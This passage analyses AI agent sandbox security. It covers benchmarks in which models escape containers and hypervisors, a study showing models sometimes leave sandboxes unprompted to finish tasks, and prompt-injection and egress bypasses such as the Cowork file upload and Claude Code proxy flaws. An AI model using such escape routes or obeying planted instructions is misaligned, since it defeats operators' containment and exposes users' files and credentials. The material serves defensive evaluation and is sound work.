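Edera argues that Firecracker removes most of the emulated devices but still gives the guest an interface to KVM, and so to the host's kernel. This describes the design correctly and fits the result. But Edera sells a rival hypervisor, which Trail of Bits has audited, so Edera benefits if people conclude that every product based on KVM has the same weakness.

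A frozen host is still a containment failure, because it stops every other virtual machine on the same computer. It is much less serious than an escape if the concern is an agent stealing data or copying itself elsewhere. The agent gained no control over the host, and the host's operator would notice the freeze.

### Planted weaknesses in containers

Dinaburg's experiment involved one model and one desktop computer. SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built, covers more models and more kinds of weakness, but it tests containers, and the researchers put the weaknesses there on purpose. It has 18 scenarios in three layers:

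- Orchestration (4 scenarios) concerns the software that starts and manages containers across many machines. In one scenario, the container's account has permission to create new, more powerful containers.
- Runtime (8 scenarios) covers containers that start with excessive privileges or access, and two old flaws in runc.
- Kernel (6 scenarios) consists mostly of Linux kernels with published flaws.

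Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined. The agent gets a command line in the container and instructions to read a file outside it. It is told that it is in a container but not which weakness is present, and it cannot search the web. Nobody monitors it or tries to stop it.

The division into layers does not distinguish software flaws from configuration mistakes. Eight of the 18 scenarios rely on mistakes in configuration or privileges, and the other ten reproduce software flaws with CVEs from 2016 to 2024. Security professionals rated the difficulty of each scenario from one to five. The six they rated one or two, which they thought an expert could exploit in half an hour or less, are all configuration mistakes, and the five they rated four or five are all software flaws.

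The original tests gave each model five attempts at each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both did well on the easy scenarios, succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level and failed every time at the two hardest levels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18% of attempts, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Many runs cost about $1. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

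Some of the lower scores partly reflect refusals and early stopping, so they may understate what the models could do. GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, but it refused four of the 18 scenarios at the outset, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using its whole budget.

Newer models soon did better. Marchand and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with a limit of 100 million tokens. It escaped at least once in every scenario and failed 14 times in total. If it had the usual 90 attempts, its success rate was about 84%. The token limit was 40 times larger than in the original tests, so the improvement does not come from the model alone.

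In all 14 failures, the sandbox stopped responding after the agent's exploits had damaged it. The same happened in about half to two-thirds of the other new models' failures. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. By that rule, Dinaburg's Januscape attempt would also count as a failure.

Because the weaknesses were planted, these percentages measure how well a model exploits a flaw that is present. A perfect score does not mean that Mythos Preview could escape every container, and the benchmark does not measure how often real containers have such flaws. Some do occur in practice. Daytona, a product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined, starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode by default, which is one of the easiest scenarios in the benchmark.

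During the benchmark's development, models also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended. Two used default login details in the virtual machine around the container, and the other two used kernel flaws different from the ones the scenarios were meant to test. This is limited but useful evidence about where unplanned faults arise. The researchers specialise in sandbox escapes and were building a system to contain agents that were trying to escape, yet they left default credentials in place. The virtual machine software itself did not fail. This case fits Anthropic's warning about whatever a developer sets up personally more closely than anything in the official scores does.

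### Misconfigured and hardened containers compared

Arnaud Fanthomme, a research scientist at the security company Escape, describes a later test in Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), an article that Escape sponsored. His team built 11 containers, nine with a single misconfiguration and two that it believed to be secure. One of those two used a hardened runc configuration and the other added gVisor. The team truthfully told each agent that it was taking part in an authorised exercise and had to read a file on the host, but did not tell it what was wrong with its container.

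Across 63 runs, with a budget of $2 per attempt, three of the four models (Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5) escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers. Only Opus 5.5 escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from five, each time on its first attempt, for under 30 cents and in under four minutes. No model escaped from either secure container.

The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the difference between the containers must come from their settings. This is good evidence that correct configuration stops an agent that makes a brief attempt, but weaker evidence that it stops a persistent one. In containers they could not escape, the stronger models tried between seven and 22 things and then stopped, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber kept going for hours and looked for new bugs in source code. Probably only about a dozen of the 63 runs involved the two secure containers,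 and two dollars would not pay for much of a search through the Linux kernel.

A carefully hardened sandbox can also contain a mistake that its builders missed. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a test in which nine models faced a sandbox with several layers of protection, and models independently found a gap in the rules its builders had written for the syscall filter.

Edera ran the SandboxEscapeBench scenarios on its own hypervisor. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the product blocked 16 of the 18 attacks outright. It describes one of the other two as a kernel attack whose effects were mitigated, and the other as a folder that the operator had wrongly shared with the container. The company reports an escape rate of zero for a properly configured deployment. That figure treats the shared folder as the customer's mistake, which is reasonable, since no hypervisor can protect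 files that the operator has shared with the guest. But the results provide little evidence of how strong Edera's hypervisor is, because Marchand and colleagues designed the scenarios around weaknesses in containers and excluded attacks on hypervisors.

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) compares a virtual machine directly with a network proxy. Red Hat ran the same coding agent's container inside a Kata virtual machine, inside NVIDIA's OpenShell (which combines a proxy with restrictions on files and syscalls), and inside both. It used scripted attacks rather than relying on an agent to carry them out.

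| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an unapproved address | Secrets left | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy Fail, the kernel flaw from spring 2026 | Contained | Crossed into another container | Contained |

A hypervisor does not filter network traffic by destination, so the secrets left the virtual machine even though it was working as designed. OpenShell depends on the host's kernel, so it could not help once the kernel failed. In this test, the decades-old kernel failed and the new proxy blocked the request, the reverse of what Anthropic reported. The proxy's test was easy, however, because the script made one plain request to an address that was not on the approved list, whereas Anthropic's proxy failed on an address that was. Red Hat also sells the virtual machine product and presents combining it with OpenShell as one practical approach.

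### When nobody tells the agent to escape

In all the agent tests described so far, someone had told the agent to get out. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) examines what Anthropic's models do without that instruction. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often this happened by up to 96%.

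These figures measure models' willingness to leave a sandbox in situations that O'Rahilly and Kaviani designed to be tempting, not the strength of the isolation. They make the other results harder to dismiss. Since models sometimes leave without orders, an easy way out is a risk during ordinary work as well as when people misuse the models.

### Were the hosts too easy?

One objection to these results is that the hosts were old, had too many features or had been weakened on purpose. The hosts in SandboxEscapeBench and nine of Escape's 11 containers were indeed weakened on purpose. These tests show that an agent will find and use a bad setting quickly and cheaply, but they give no reason to distrust a sound container.

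The reply also applies to part of Dinaburg's experiment. A current kernel blocked the Januscape route, and a current libslirp blocked the next one. The reply is less convincing for the final escape, because Dinaburg had by then installed the latest QEMU with few features, and three of the four flaws were previously unknown. The disabled processor protections apparently made no difference, as the agent gave up trying to exploit their absence.

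The fourth flaw was already fixed in newer kernels, so that particular chain would have failed on a host running one. The agent might well have found a substitute, because Edera notes that it had also discovered a memory error in QEMU's display code and set it aside as less reliable. The test was also realistic for the many developers who, like Dinaburg, run agents on desktops with a version of Linux that updates slowly.

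Age was weaker evidence of security in these cases than Anthropic's argument requires. Januscape had been in KVM for 16 years, while major public clouds adopted KVM. Fanthomme mentions another flaw, which the Chinese technology company Tencent found with the help of its own AI system. It had been in the Linux kernel's support for virtual devices for about nine years, and in one type of setup it let a guest write into QEMU on the host. On four of the five versions of Linux Tencent tested, any user could reach the flaw, but only because the system had left the relevant device open to everyone. This case therefore involved both an old flaw in a primitive and a careless default setting.

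People have fixed the flaws they found in code that has been exposed for a long time. AI models can now search the same code more cheaply, and they are finding some flaws that people missed. The same searches can help defenders if the fixes reach users, but in the libslirp case they had not.

### What an attack costs, and the question of cloud hypervisors

The tests give a rough idea of how much effort an escape takes. A cheap model can exploit an obvious misconfiguration for less than a dollar. Exploiting old, published flaws in a runtime or kernel costs more. A run that used all 100 million tokens would cost around $40 if 2.5 million tokens cost about $1, though prices differ between models. New flaws in QEMU and KVM took a specialised model about half a day, which is very little time for a working escape from a mainstream hypervisor. Few operators could assume that such an attack would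 be too expensive to attempt.

None of these tests attacked a hardened cloud hypervisor, so the scale has no entry for one. The closest was the Firecracker attempt, in which one model failed once. That is weak evidence that a better model, or the same one with more time, would also fail. Firecracker has serious flaws from time to time, such as the PCI flaw that AWS disclosed in 2026, but that flaw affected only hosts with a non-default option switched on. To escape, an agent would have to find a flaw that worked against the settings a provider uses in practice.

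It would also have to do this from inside the guest, with less information about the host than Dinaburg's agent could get, and it could not make many mistakes without risking detection. Dinaburg restarted the computer after each freeze and let the agent continue, but a cloud provider would have good reason to investigate if its servers kept freezing while running one customer's virtual machine. The protection this gives depends on whether the provider watches for such crashes and how quickly it stops the customer responsible, which none of the tests measured.

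## Network filters and proxies around the sandbox

An agent that can reach a stranger over the network can send them a user's files without breaking a hypervisor. Most useful agents need some network access, for example to install software or call a language model, so operators often allow connections only to an approved list of destinations, called an egress allowlist.

The network filter matters because operators cannot rely on the model to refuse. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user and looked normal, so Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment, such as egress controls, would have stopped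 the transfer.

### How an allowlist works

All of the agent's traffic has to pass through a filter, usually a proxy like Claude Code's, which checks each destination against the list and forwards or refuses the connection. A numerical internet address is a poor way to identify the destination, because one address can serve many unrelated websites and large services change their addresses. Most filters therefore check names, which they usually get from the program they are supposed to restrict.

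In Claude Code, the program has to request each connection through the proxy. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes a different approach at Vercel, a cloud hosting company that built its sandbox on Firecracker microVMs. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where code inside the virtual machine cannot switch it off, and it intercepts connections even if the program doesn't request them through a proxy.

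Most of those connections use TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses. A program using TLS normally sends the server's name in readable form before the encryption starts. Vercel's firewall checks this name against the approved domains and the server's numerical address against any permitted ranges. If the connection passes, the firewall normally lets the encrypted traffic through without reading it.

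Both designs check where a connection claims to go, which leaves several gaps:

- The program may reach a different server from the one it named. In a technique called domain fronting, a program names an approved site in the readable part of the connection, then asks for another site on the same hosting network in the encrypted part. In Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a page of its product documentation, the company warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could potentially do this.
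- The approved server may pass the data on to another server.
- The approved server may offer functions that the operator did not have in mind. Anthropic warns against approving all of github.com, a site where anyone can open an account and store files.

A program can also send data out through DNS, the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses before a connection is made. DNS passes each lookup to whoever runs the domain, so a program can hide data in the names it looks up. Vercel's firewall applies its domain list to DNS for this reason. AWS left DNS open in the "sandbox mode" of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. When a researcher reported this, AWS said it would change how the documentation describes the mode but not how the mode behaves, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

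### The Claude Cowork file upload

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrated how an attacker could use Cowork to steal a user's documents.

Code in Cowork's virtual machine could contact only certain domains. One of these was Anthropic's API, which programs use to send requests to Claude and which Cowork needs in order to work. In the attack, the user's folder contained a file with hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a secret code that identifies a customer's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them through Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. The proxy forwarded the traffic because its destination was one of the allowed domains, so the files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

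The attack works only if Claude follows the hidden instructions, which newer models do less often. Anthropic reports that in one benchmark of such attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but 5–6% succeeded after an attacker had adapted the attack 100 times. An attacker who can plant many files needs only one of them to work.

PromptArmor said the weakness was already known and unresolved in Claude's code execution environment. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) likewise traced it to an older Anthropic product. Anthropic had reused the older design in Cowork, which had been available for only two days and was meant for people with less technical knowledge. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to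 Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. By May, Anthropic had described the finished repair.

The repair added a second proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and can read it. Each Cowork session gets its own temporary token, and the new proxy passes only requests that carry that token, rejecting any that use someone else's key. It also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, since an attacker could use such a fetch to pass data on.

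Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because it cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests at its servers. An agent that gained complete control inside the virtual machine could probably defeat the proxy, along with Cowork's other defences that depend on the guest's kernel. Anthropic does not discuss this drawback of the proxy's placement.

Anthropic's engineers had treated their allowlist as a set of acceptable destinations. They now think of any allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that permits every function available at that domain. For example, approving Anthropic's API had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

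Whether the proxy was at fault is debatable. Anthropic says the allowlist "correctly passed" the traffic, but Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, says the restriction was meant to help protect users from attacks that steal their data, and by that standard the proxy failed. The old proxy could only allow or refuse a whole domain, and Cowork needed this one, so stopping the upload required new code rather than a change of settings. The case therefore belongs under integration code, although the mistake was in the design rather than the programming.

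### Two bypasses in Claude Code

The two Claude Code flaws were ordinary programming errors in sandbox-runtime, an open-source library written by Anthropic that Claude Code uses to restrict network access. They affected only people who had switched the sandbox on.

The first flaw was that the library applied no network restriction when the allowlist was empty, although an operator who approves no domains presumably wants the agent to have no network access. The code used one test, whether the list had any entries, to decide both whether to start the filtering proxy and whether to restrict the network. The fix separated the two decisions.

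GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits the report to a developer with the username bendrucker. Aonan Guan, a security researcher at Wyze Labs, found the same flaw independently a few days later. Anthropic fixed the library within about a week of the first report. Claude Code users were exposed from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, until an update on 26 November, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

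Guan made the second flaw public on 20 May 2026. It was in the proxy's handling of SOCKS5, a protocol programs use to connect through a proxy. An attacker could write a hostname containing a null byte, a character that some software treats as the end of a piece of text and other software treats as an ordinary character. The filter read the whole hostname and matched it to an approved domain, but the operating system stopped at the null byte and connected to the attacker's server. This worked only if the operator had approved a wildcard, meaning every name under some domain, and the attacker could run code in the sandbox, for example through hidden instructions to the model.

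This flaw lasted a little over five months, from the sandbox's release until Anthropic shipped a fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026. Guan instead dates the fix to version 2.1.90. Anthropic had added the fix to its public code on 27 March, so for four days anyone watching that code could have learned of the flaw before most users had the update.

Guan reported the flaw on 3 April. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because its own team had already found the problem, a timeline Guan does not dispute (Lyons, 2026, *Even Claude agrees*). Guan complains that Anthropic published no security notice for Claude Code users about either flaw. He argues that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none, since people with no sandbox at least know they are unprotected. That slightly overstates the problem, because the limits on writing files still worked. But a developer who trusts the filter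 may well let the agent run unattended on a computer that holds passwords. Guan advises anyone who ran it that way with a wildcard to treat the whole period as a possible data theft.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

On 12 October 2026 the security startup AIR published a way to get data past Vercel's firewall. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the method relies on digital certificates, which computers exchange to prove their identity. The sandboxed agent sends a specially made certificate to an approved server. When the approved server checks the certificate, it contacts a second server, which the attacker controls, and that request carries the data. Certificates can include web addresses where a checking program may look for further information, and AIR probably used this feature.

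The sandbox never connects to the attacker, so its firewall has nothing suspicious to block or record. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said that "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine". Anthropic similarly says that when outside content misleads an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. In both cases, an operator who checks the logs afterwards may find no trace of the theft.

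Hoffman described the flaw as apparently longstanding but gave no start date. It cannot be older than the domain filter, which Vercel added to an existing sandbox. When Smalley's report appeared, there was no fix. Vercel had told AIR that it needed time and did not yet know how to repair the flaw. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited it but could not rule that out.

It is hard to say whether the fault lies in the approved server or in Vercel's filter. The server has wider network access than the agent and passes on the agent's data. That makes it a boundary service, like the package proxy through which an OpenAI model reached the internet in July 2026 (GitLab, 2026). Changing how the server checks certificates would stop the leak, but AIR treats the problem as a flaw in Vercel's filter, and Vercel is looking for a fix on its side. If Vercel finds a fix that makes the filter do its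 existing job, the case will also count under integration code.

### New code or a hard task?

Anthropic's explanation is that its proxy was new and little tested. Alternatively, network filtering may be hard for anyone, because a filter has to predict how other programs will treat the same name or message.

One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine that each company had used a mature, widely deployed proxy with the same list of approved domains. Such a proxy would very likely not have had the empty-list error, since blocking everything is a basic function that many users would have tested. It probably would not have had the null-byte error either, because programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades and a well-tested proxy should reject a hostname containing a null byte. Newness and thin review explain these two flaws well. Publishing the code helped with the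 empty-list error, which outsiders found within about a month, but the null-byte error stayed in the same public code for more than five months.

A mature proxy would not have helped Cowork. If its allowlist included Anthropic's API, it would have forwarded the attacker's upload just as Anthropic's own proxy did, unless someone had also configured it to check the account. It probably would not have helped Vercel either, because the traffic went to an approved server and the leak happened afterwards. The proxy's code contained no error that more years of attacks could have revealed.

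Vercel's engineers also knew about this kind of problem. Two months before AIR's announcement, Tuttle listed several ways code can get past a network boundary: an open DNS service, an empty allowlist that lets everything through, a hostname that two programs read differently, and a trusted package service that relays traffic. The list covers the Claude Code flaws and the OpenAI incident, but AIR still found another path. Vercel (2026) had invited researchers to attack the firewall for two weeks in August, with up to $1 million in rewards for the sandbox as a whole. It is unclear whether anyone reported the certificate problem then.

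An earlier Vercel contest provides some further evidence that the task is hard. Vercel offered $50,000 for each distinct way to get a flaw called React2Shell past its web application firewall, which inspects requests coming into a website and blocks harmful ones. According to Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses*, 116 researchers took part and Vercel confirmed 20 different techniques. Hacktron, whose team earned $170,000 of the rewards, attributes the bypasses to differences in how the firewall and the programs behind it read the same request. The null-byte flaw in Claude Code was an error of this type. But Vercel's rules against React2Shell were new, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the difficulty of the task and how much from untested rules.

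Experience may still matter when a team writes its network policies. Tuttle recommends approving a single storage area instead of a cloud provider's whole network, the same principle that Anthropic learned from Cowork. A team that had run egress controls for years might have asked who else could receive files at an approved domain. Installing a well-tested proxy does not give a team that knowledge.

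New code therefore accounts for about half of these cases. Replacing a custom proxy with an established one should prevent simple programming errors, but an approved domain will still be unsafe if strangers can receive data there or if its servers forward data elsewhere.

### Narrower permissions and their cost

Operators can reduce what an approved destination allows. Tuttle describes three measures available in Vercel's product:

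- Limit access by time. An agent can download its software packages during setup and lose access to the package registry before it runs any untrusted code.
- Limit the kind of request. The firewall can approve one operation at a service and refuse the others.
- Keep credentials outside. The firewall adds the password or key to a request after it leaves the virtual machine, so the agent never has a copy to leak.

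The last two would make many thefts harder, and Anthropic repaired Cowork essentially by limiting requests by account. Neither would necessarily stop a leak like AIR's if the operator has to approve the server that passes the data on. Both also require the firewall to decrypt traffic, so the sandbox has to trust a certificate that the firewall controls. Vercel decrypts traffic only for the domains where an operator requests it.

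These measures make the filter more complicated. Anthropic advises developers to be wary of custom components, but it fixed a failed proxy with another custom proxy. It also tells Claude Code users with stricter needs, in its documentation, to supply a proxy that decrypts traffic. This is consistent with its advice only if those users can find a well-tested proxy.

A filter that handles credentials also becomes a more valuable target. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that exposed developers' keys to third-party agent kits. After a developer approved a harmless kit, a malicious update could redirect the keys to an attacker's server. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, these were the developer's real keys for services such as Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and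 version 0.55.0 fixes the flaw. Rashidi lists this kind of one-time authorisation check among the common design defects.

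## Files, settings and commands trusted outside the sandbox

A coding agent has to edit project files, so its sandbox nearly always lets it write to the project folder. Other programs on the developer's computer read the same folder, usually from outside the sandbox and with the developer's full access. A code editor reads settings there, and Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can find the names of helper programs to run. If the agent writes a file that one of these programs treats as an instruction, it can run a command of its choice on the host without breaking the sandbox.

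Cursor, an AI code editor, had a flaw that involved this kind of trust. It read some of its hooks, which are commands it runs automatically at certain moments, from a settings file in the project folder.

1. The agent writes a hook into the settings file. It might do this because a document it read contained hidden instructions, or for reasons of its own. The sandbox allows the change because the file is inside the project folder.
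2. The agent finishes its turn.
3. Cursor, which runs outside the sandbox, reads the file and runs the command with the developer's access. It does not ask for approval.

The sandbox enforced its rules correctly, but they applied only to the agent's processes, and Cursor's own process ran the command. The command is also hard to notice because it runs after the agent has stopped. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-48124* records that version 3.0.0 fixed the flaw, and that a malicious project could also have come with such a file.

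### Seven findings in four coding agents

The security company Pillar published the Cursor hook flaw and six other findings in July 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes how Pillar found and reproduced them over several months in Cursor, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity. Pillar sells software that watches for trust handoffs on developers' computers, so it gains if customers think the problem is serious and widespread. The vendors' responses are a useful check on its account.

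| Product | What the agent wrote or reached | What acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project | Cursor itself | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's copy of Python | The editor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A task file for the editor | The editor's task runner | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity; Pillar lists no fix |
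| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox's rules left open | macOS | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity; Pillar lists no fix |
| Codex | A Git command that needed no approval | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's local control connection | Docker's background service | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0; unclear for the other two |

Cohen and colleagues sort these into four failure modes. The largest group, with four of the seven findings, is project settings that are effectively programs. The Cursor hook is one example. In another, the agent replaced the project's own copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Cursor's Python extension then ran the replacement while checking which interpreters the project had. A developer would not think of this check as running anything.

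The Git finding shows why it is hard to protect such files by name. Cursor's sandbox rules protected Git's settings only in their usual folder, .git, but Git also accepts a folder with a different name. The settings can name a helper program that watches for changed files, and Cursor's Git extension caused that program to run. In Antigravity, the agent wrote a task file, which tells an editor how to build or test a project. The host later ran the task automatically, even though Google's Secure Mode was on.

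Antigravity's Seatbelt profile on macOS was a denylist, a set of rules that permits everything except what it names. Whoever writes a denylist has to think of every dangerous service the operating system offers, and Google's engineers missed some. Claude Code's Seatbelt rules instead forbid writing outside a few named folders, so the same isolation primitive can give quite different protection in two products.

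Codex had a list of commands that it treated as read-only and let the agent run without approval. One was a Git command for displaying past changes. With certain arguments, that command can also write files or start other programs, but Codex checked only its name. Claude Code's permission rules have a similar weakness.

The last mode involves daemons, programs that run in the background and carry out requests. Docker's daemon, which creates containers, normally runs as the administrator on Linux and will share any folder on the host with a container, as AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains. Anyone who can send it requests therefore effectively controls the machine. Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should have this access.

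On a Mac the damage is somewhat smaller. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail*, an agent in Cursor's sandbox could use Docker to read and change the user's home folder and to run commands with the user's privileges. This required Docker Desktop and a tool for setting up development containers, which many programmers have installed. AI-Jail, another sandbox for agents, exposed Docker in the same way. Its developer found the problem and changed AI-Jail so that users have to switch Docker access on and see a warning when they do.

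### Where the fault lay in the seven cases

None of the seven cases counts as a failure of an isolation primitive. Seatbelt enforced the rules each product gave it, and Pillar did not need a kernel flaw.

The Codex command list counts as integration code, because Codex's own check was wrong about what a command could do. Antigravity's Seatbelt profile and the open connection to Docker are configuration faults. The profile is a setting for a component that works as designed, although one could argue that it is part of the developer's code, since it ships inside the product and few users will ever see it. Docker doesn't count as a faulty boundary service, because it had no flaw and did what any permitted caller can ask of it.

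The other four cases are trust handoffs, and two of them are also failures of integration code. Cursor's sandbox rules failed to protect Git's settings as intended, and Cursor ran a hook without the approval its users would expect. In the Python case, no component failed at its existing job. The sandbox allowed a change inside the project, the extension inspected the project's interpreter as it always had, and the combination allowed the escape.

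Anthropic's advice to distrust the parts a developer builds itself fits these results fairly well, since Cursor, OpenAI and Google had each written rules that missed something. But a developer following it would not have been very suspicious of Git, Docker or an editor's task files, which millions of programmers have used for years. These tools worked as documented, so more years of attacks would not have led to a fix. Their designers assumed that a person had written a project's settings or at least chosen to trust them, and an agent that edits the project breaks that assumption.

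### Checking the fixes

Public vulnerability records confirm three of the seven findings, all in Cursor. The evidence for the other four is mainly Pillar's account of what the vendors told it. When Pillar published, CVE numbers were still pending for the Git flaw in Cursor and the command flaw in Codex, but both vendors had released fixes and OpenAI had paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

The status of the Docker flaw is less clear than Pillar's summary suggests. Cohen and colleagues mark it as fixed, and Techzine reports the same for all three affected products. But Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) names only Cursor. Lisichkin's longer account of the flaw, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (2026), discusses Codex under a heading that describes the behaviour as "not intended, but not a bug either", which suggests that Codex may not have been fixed. An operator who relies on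 Codex or Gemini CLI should probably assume the agent can reach Docker unless a test shows otherwise.

The fix for the Python flaw came later than the others. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73217* lists 3.1.2 as the corrected version, so a developer who upgraded to Cursor 3.0.0 to fix the hook, Git and Docker flaws was still exposed to the Python flaw.

Cursor 3.0 came out on 2 April 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). It also fixed two sandbox escapes found by Cato AI Labs, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An ordinary-looking prompt could trigger them without the user clicking or approving anything. In total, the release closed at least five routes out of the sandbox. The record for the Docker flaw did not appear until 11 August, more than four months after the fix, so anyone who checked Cursor against a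 vulnerability database before then would not have found it.

Google accepted the two Antigravity findings as valid security vulnerabilities and told Pillar that the work was "of exceptional quality", but it reduced their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. For the Seatbelt flaw, it said an attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions.

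Google's reasoning is fair as an estimate of how often criminals will succeed, but it is less convincing if the sandbox is meant to contain the agent. A model that tries to get past a restriction to finish its task can write the task file itself, without an attacker misleading it. In O'Rahilly and Kaviani's tests, models sometimes left a sandbox to finish a task.

### When the agent's own settings are writable

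An agent program also reads the project folder. Its settings can control which commands need approval, whether the sandbox is on, and what runs at startup. If the agent can change those settings from inside the sandbox, it can set up an escape that takes effect in the next session.

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber call this a configuration-based sandbox escape in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*. They work for Cymulate, which sells simulated attacks for testing a company's defences and offers customers simulations of these flaws. They first examined hooks in Claude Code, then looked for the same weakness elsewhere, and report reproducing it in tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

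The Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-25725, affected its Linux sandbox, which uses bubblewrap. Bubblewrap can make individual files read-only while leaving the folder around them writable. When Claude Code started a sandbox, it made the project's settings file read-only if the file existed. Most projects have no such file. In those projects, a program in the sandbox could create the file and put a hook in it. The hook ran on the host the next time the developer started Claude Code in that project.

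Bubblewrap worked correctly, but Claude Code had given it the wrong boundary. The fault is therefore in the integration code and in the handoff from the sandbox to the next session. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) notes that Claude Code explicitly protected a second settings file in the same folder. Anthropic's engineers evidently knew that a sandboxed program should not be able to edit settings, but overlooked that a settings file might be missing.

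Cursor later turned out to be running hooks from the second file. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) explains that the danger came from a compatibility feature. Cursor had adopted a rival's settings format, but its sandbox did not protect the file as the rival's did. Two products that each protect their own files can still be unsafe on the same computer, because each can act on files that the other lets an agent write.

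Anthropic fixed the Claude Code flaw in version 2.1.2, 16 days after Cymulate reported it on 5 January 2026. Kalendarov and colleagues call the flaw critical in their summary, but its official score of 7.7 rates it as high, one level below critical. They also say that it made every project vulnerable by default, but this is true only for people who had switched the sandbox on, because without it the agent had no boundary to escape from.

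Google's response was slower. Gemini CLI can run in a container, and that container had write access to the settings folder on the host. A program in the container could change the user's general settings. The next time the user started Gemini CLI in any folder, those changes would take effect on the host before a sandbox had started. The same folder held a token that gave access to the user's Google account. A program in the container could read the token and send it out without waiting for the host to load a changed file.

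On 7 January 2026, Kalendarov and colleagues reported this and a separate flaw in how Gemini CLI finds programs on Windows. When they published on 7 April, Google had not released a fix or told them of a decision. Google's code had connected the container to a folder that should have stayed outside it. The container itself had no flaw in these cases either.

Another Claude Code flaw involved symbolic links, files that point to another location. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes how a sandboxed program could create a link inside the project that pointed outside it. The sandbox blocked the program from writing through the link, but Claude Code's own file tools run outside the sandbox, and when they later wrote to that path, they followed the link out of the project. Earlier flaws in runc and Kata's file-sharing helper were similar. In all three cases, a program with wide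 access trusted a path that a less privileged program could change.

OpenAI's Codex had an even simpler boundary error, CVE-2025-59532, which OpenAI fixed in version 0.39.0 in September 2025. The sandbox was supposed to limit writing to the folder where the user had started the session, but a mistake in Codex's setup code meant that the sandbox could instead use a working folder named by the model. The model could move the boundary by asking to work in a different folder, and the operating system would then enforce the wrong limit. The restriction on network access was set separately and still worked.

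### Before the user has agreed to anything

When developers first open Claude Code in a folder, it asks whether they trust that folder. It is meant to ask before it uses anything in the folder, but some versions didn't always wait for the answer. CVE-2025-59536, fixed in version 1.0.111, allowed a project to make Claude Code run code before the developer had answered. CVE-2026-21852, fixed in version 2.0.65, allowed a project's settings to direct Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent some of these requests, which included the developer's API key, before it showed the question.

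A sandbox could not have helped, because the agent program was running outside it and the model had not yet done anything. The startup steps ran in the wrong order, and moving the question to the right point fixed the errors. These are integration failures in the strict sense, because Claude Code was already supposed to wait for an answer.

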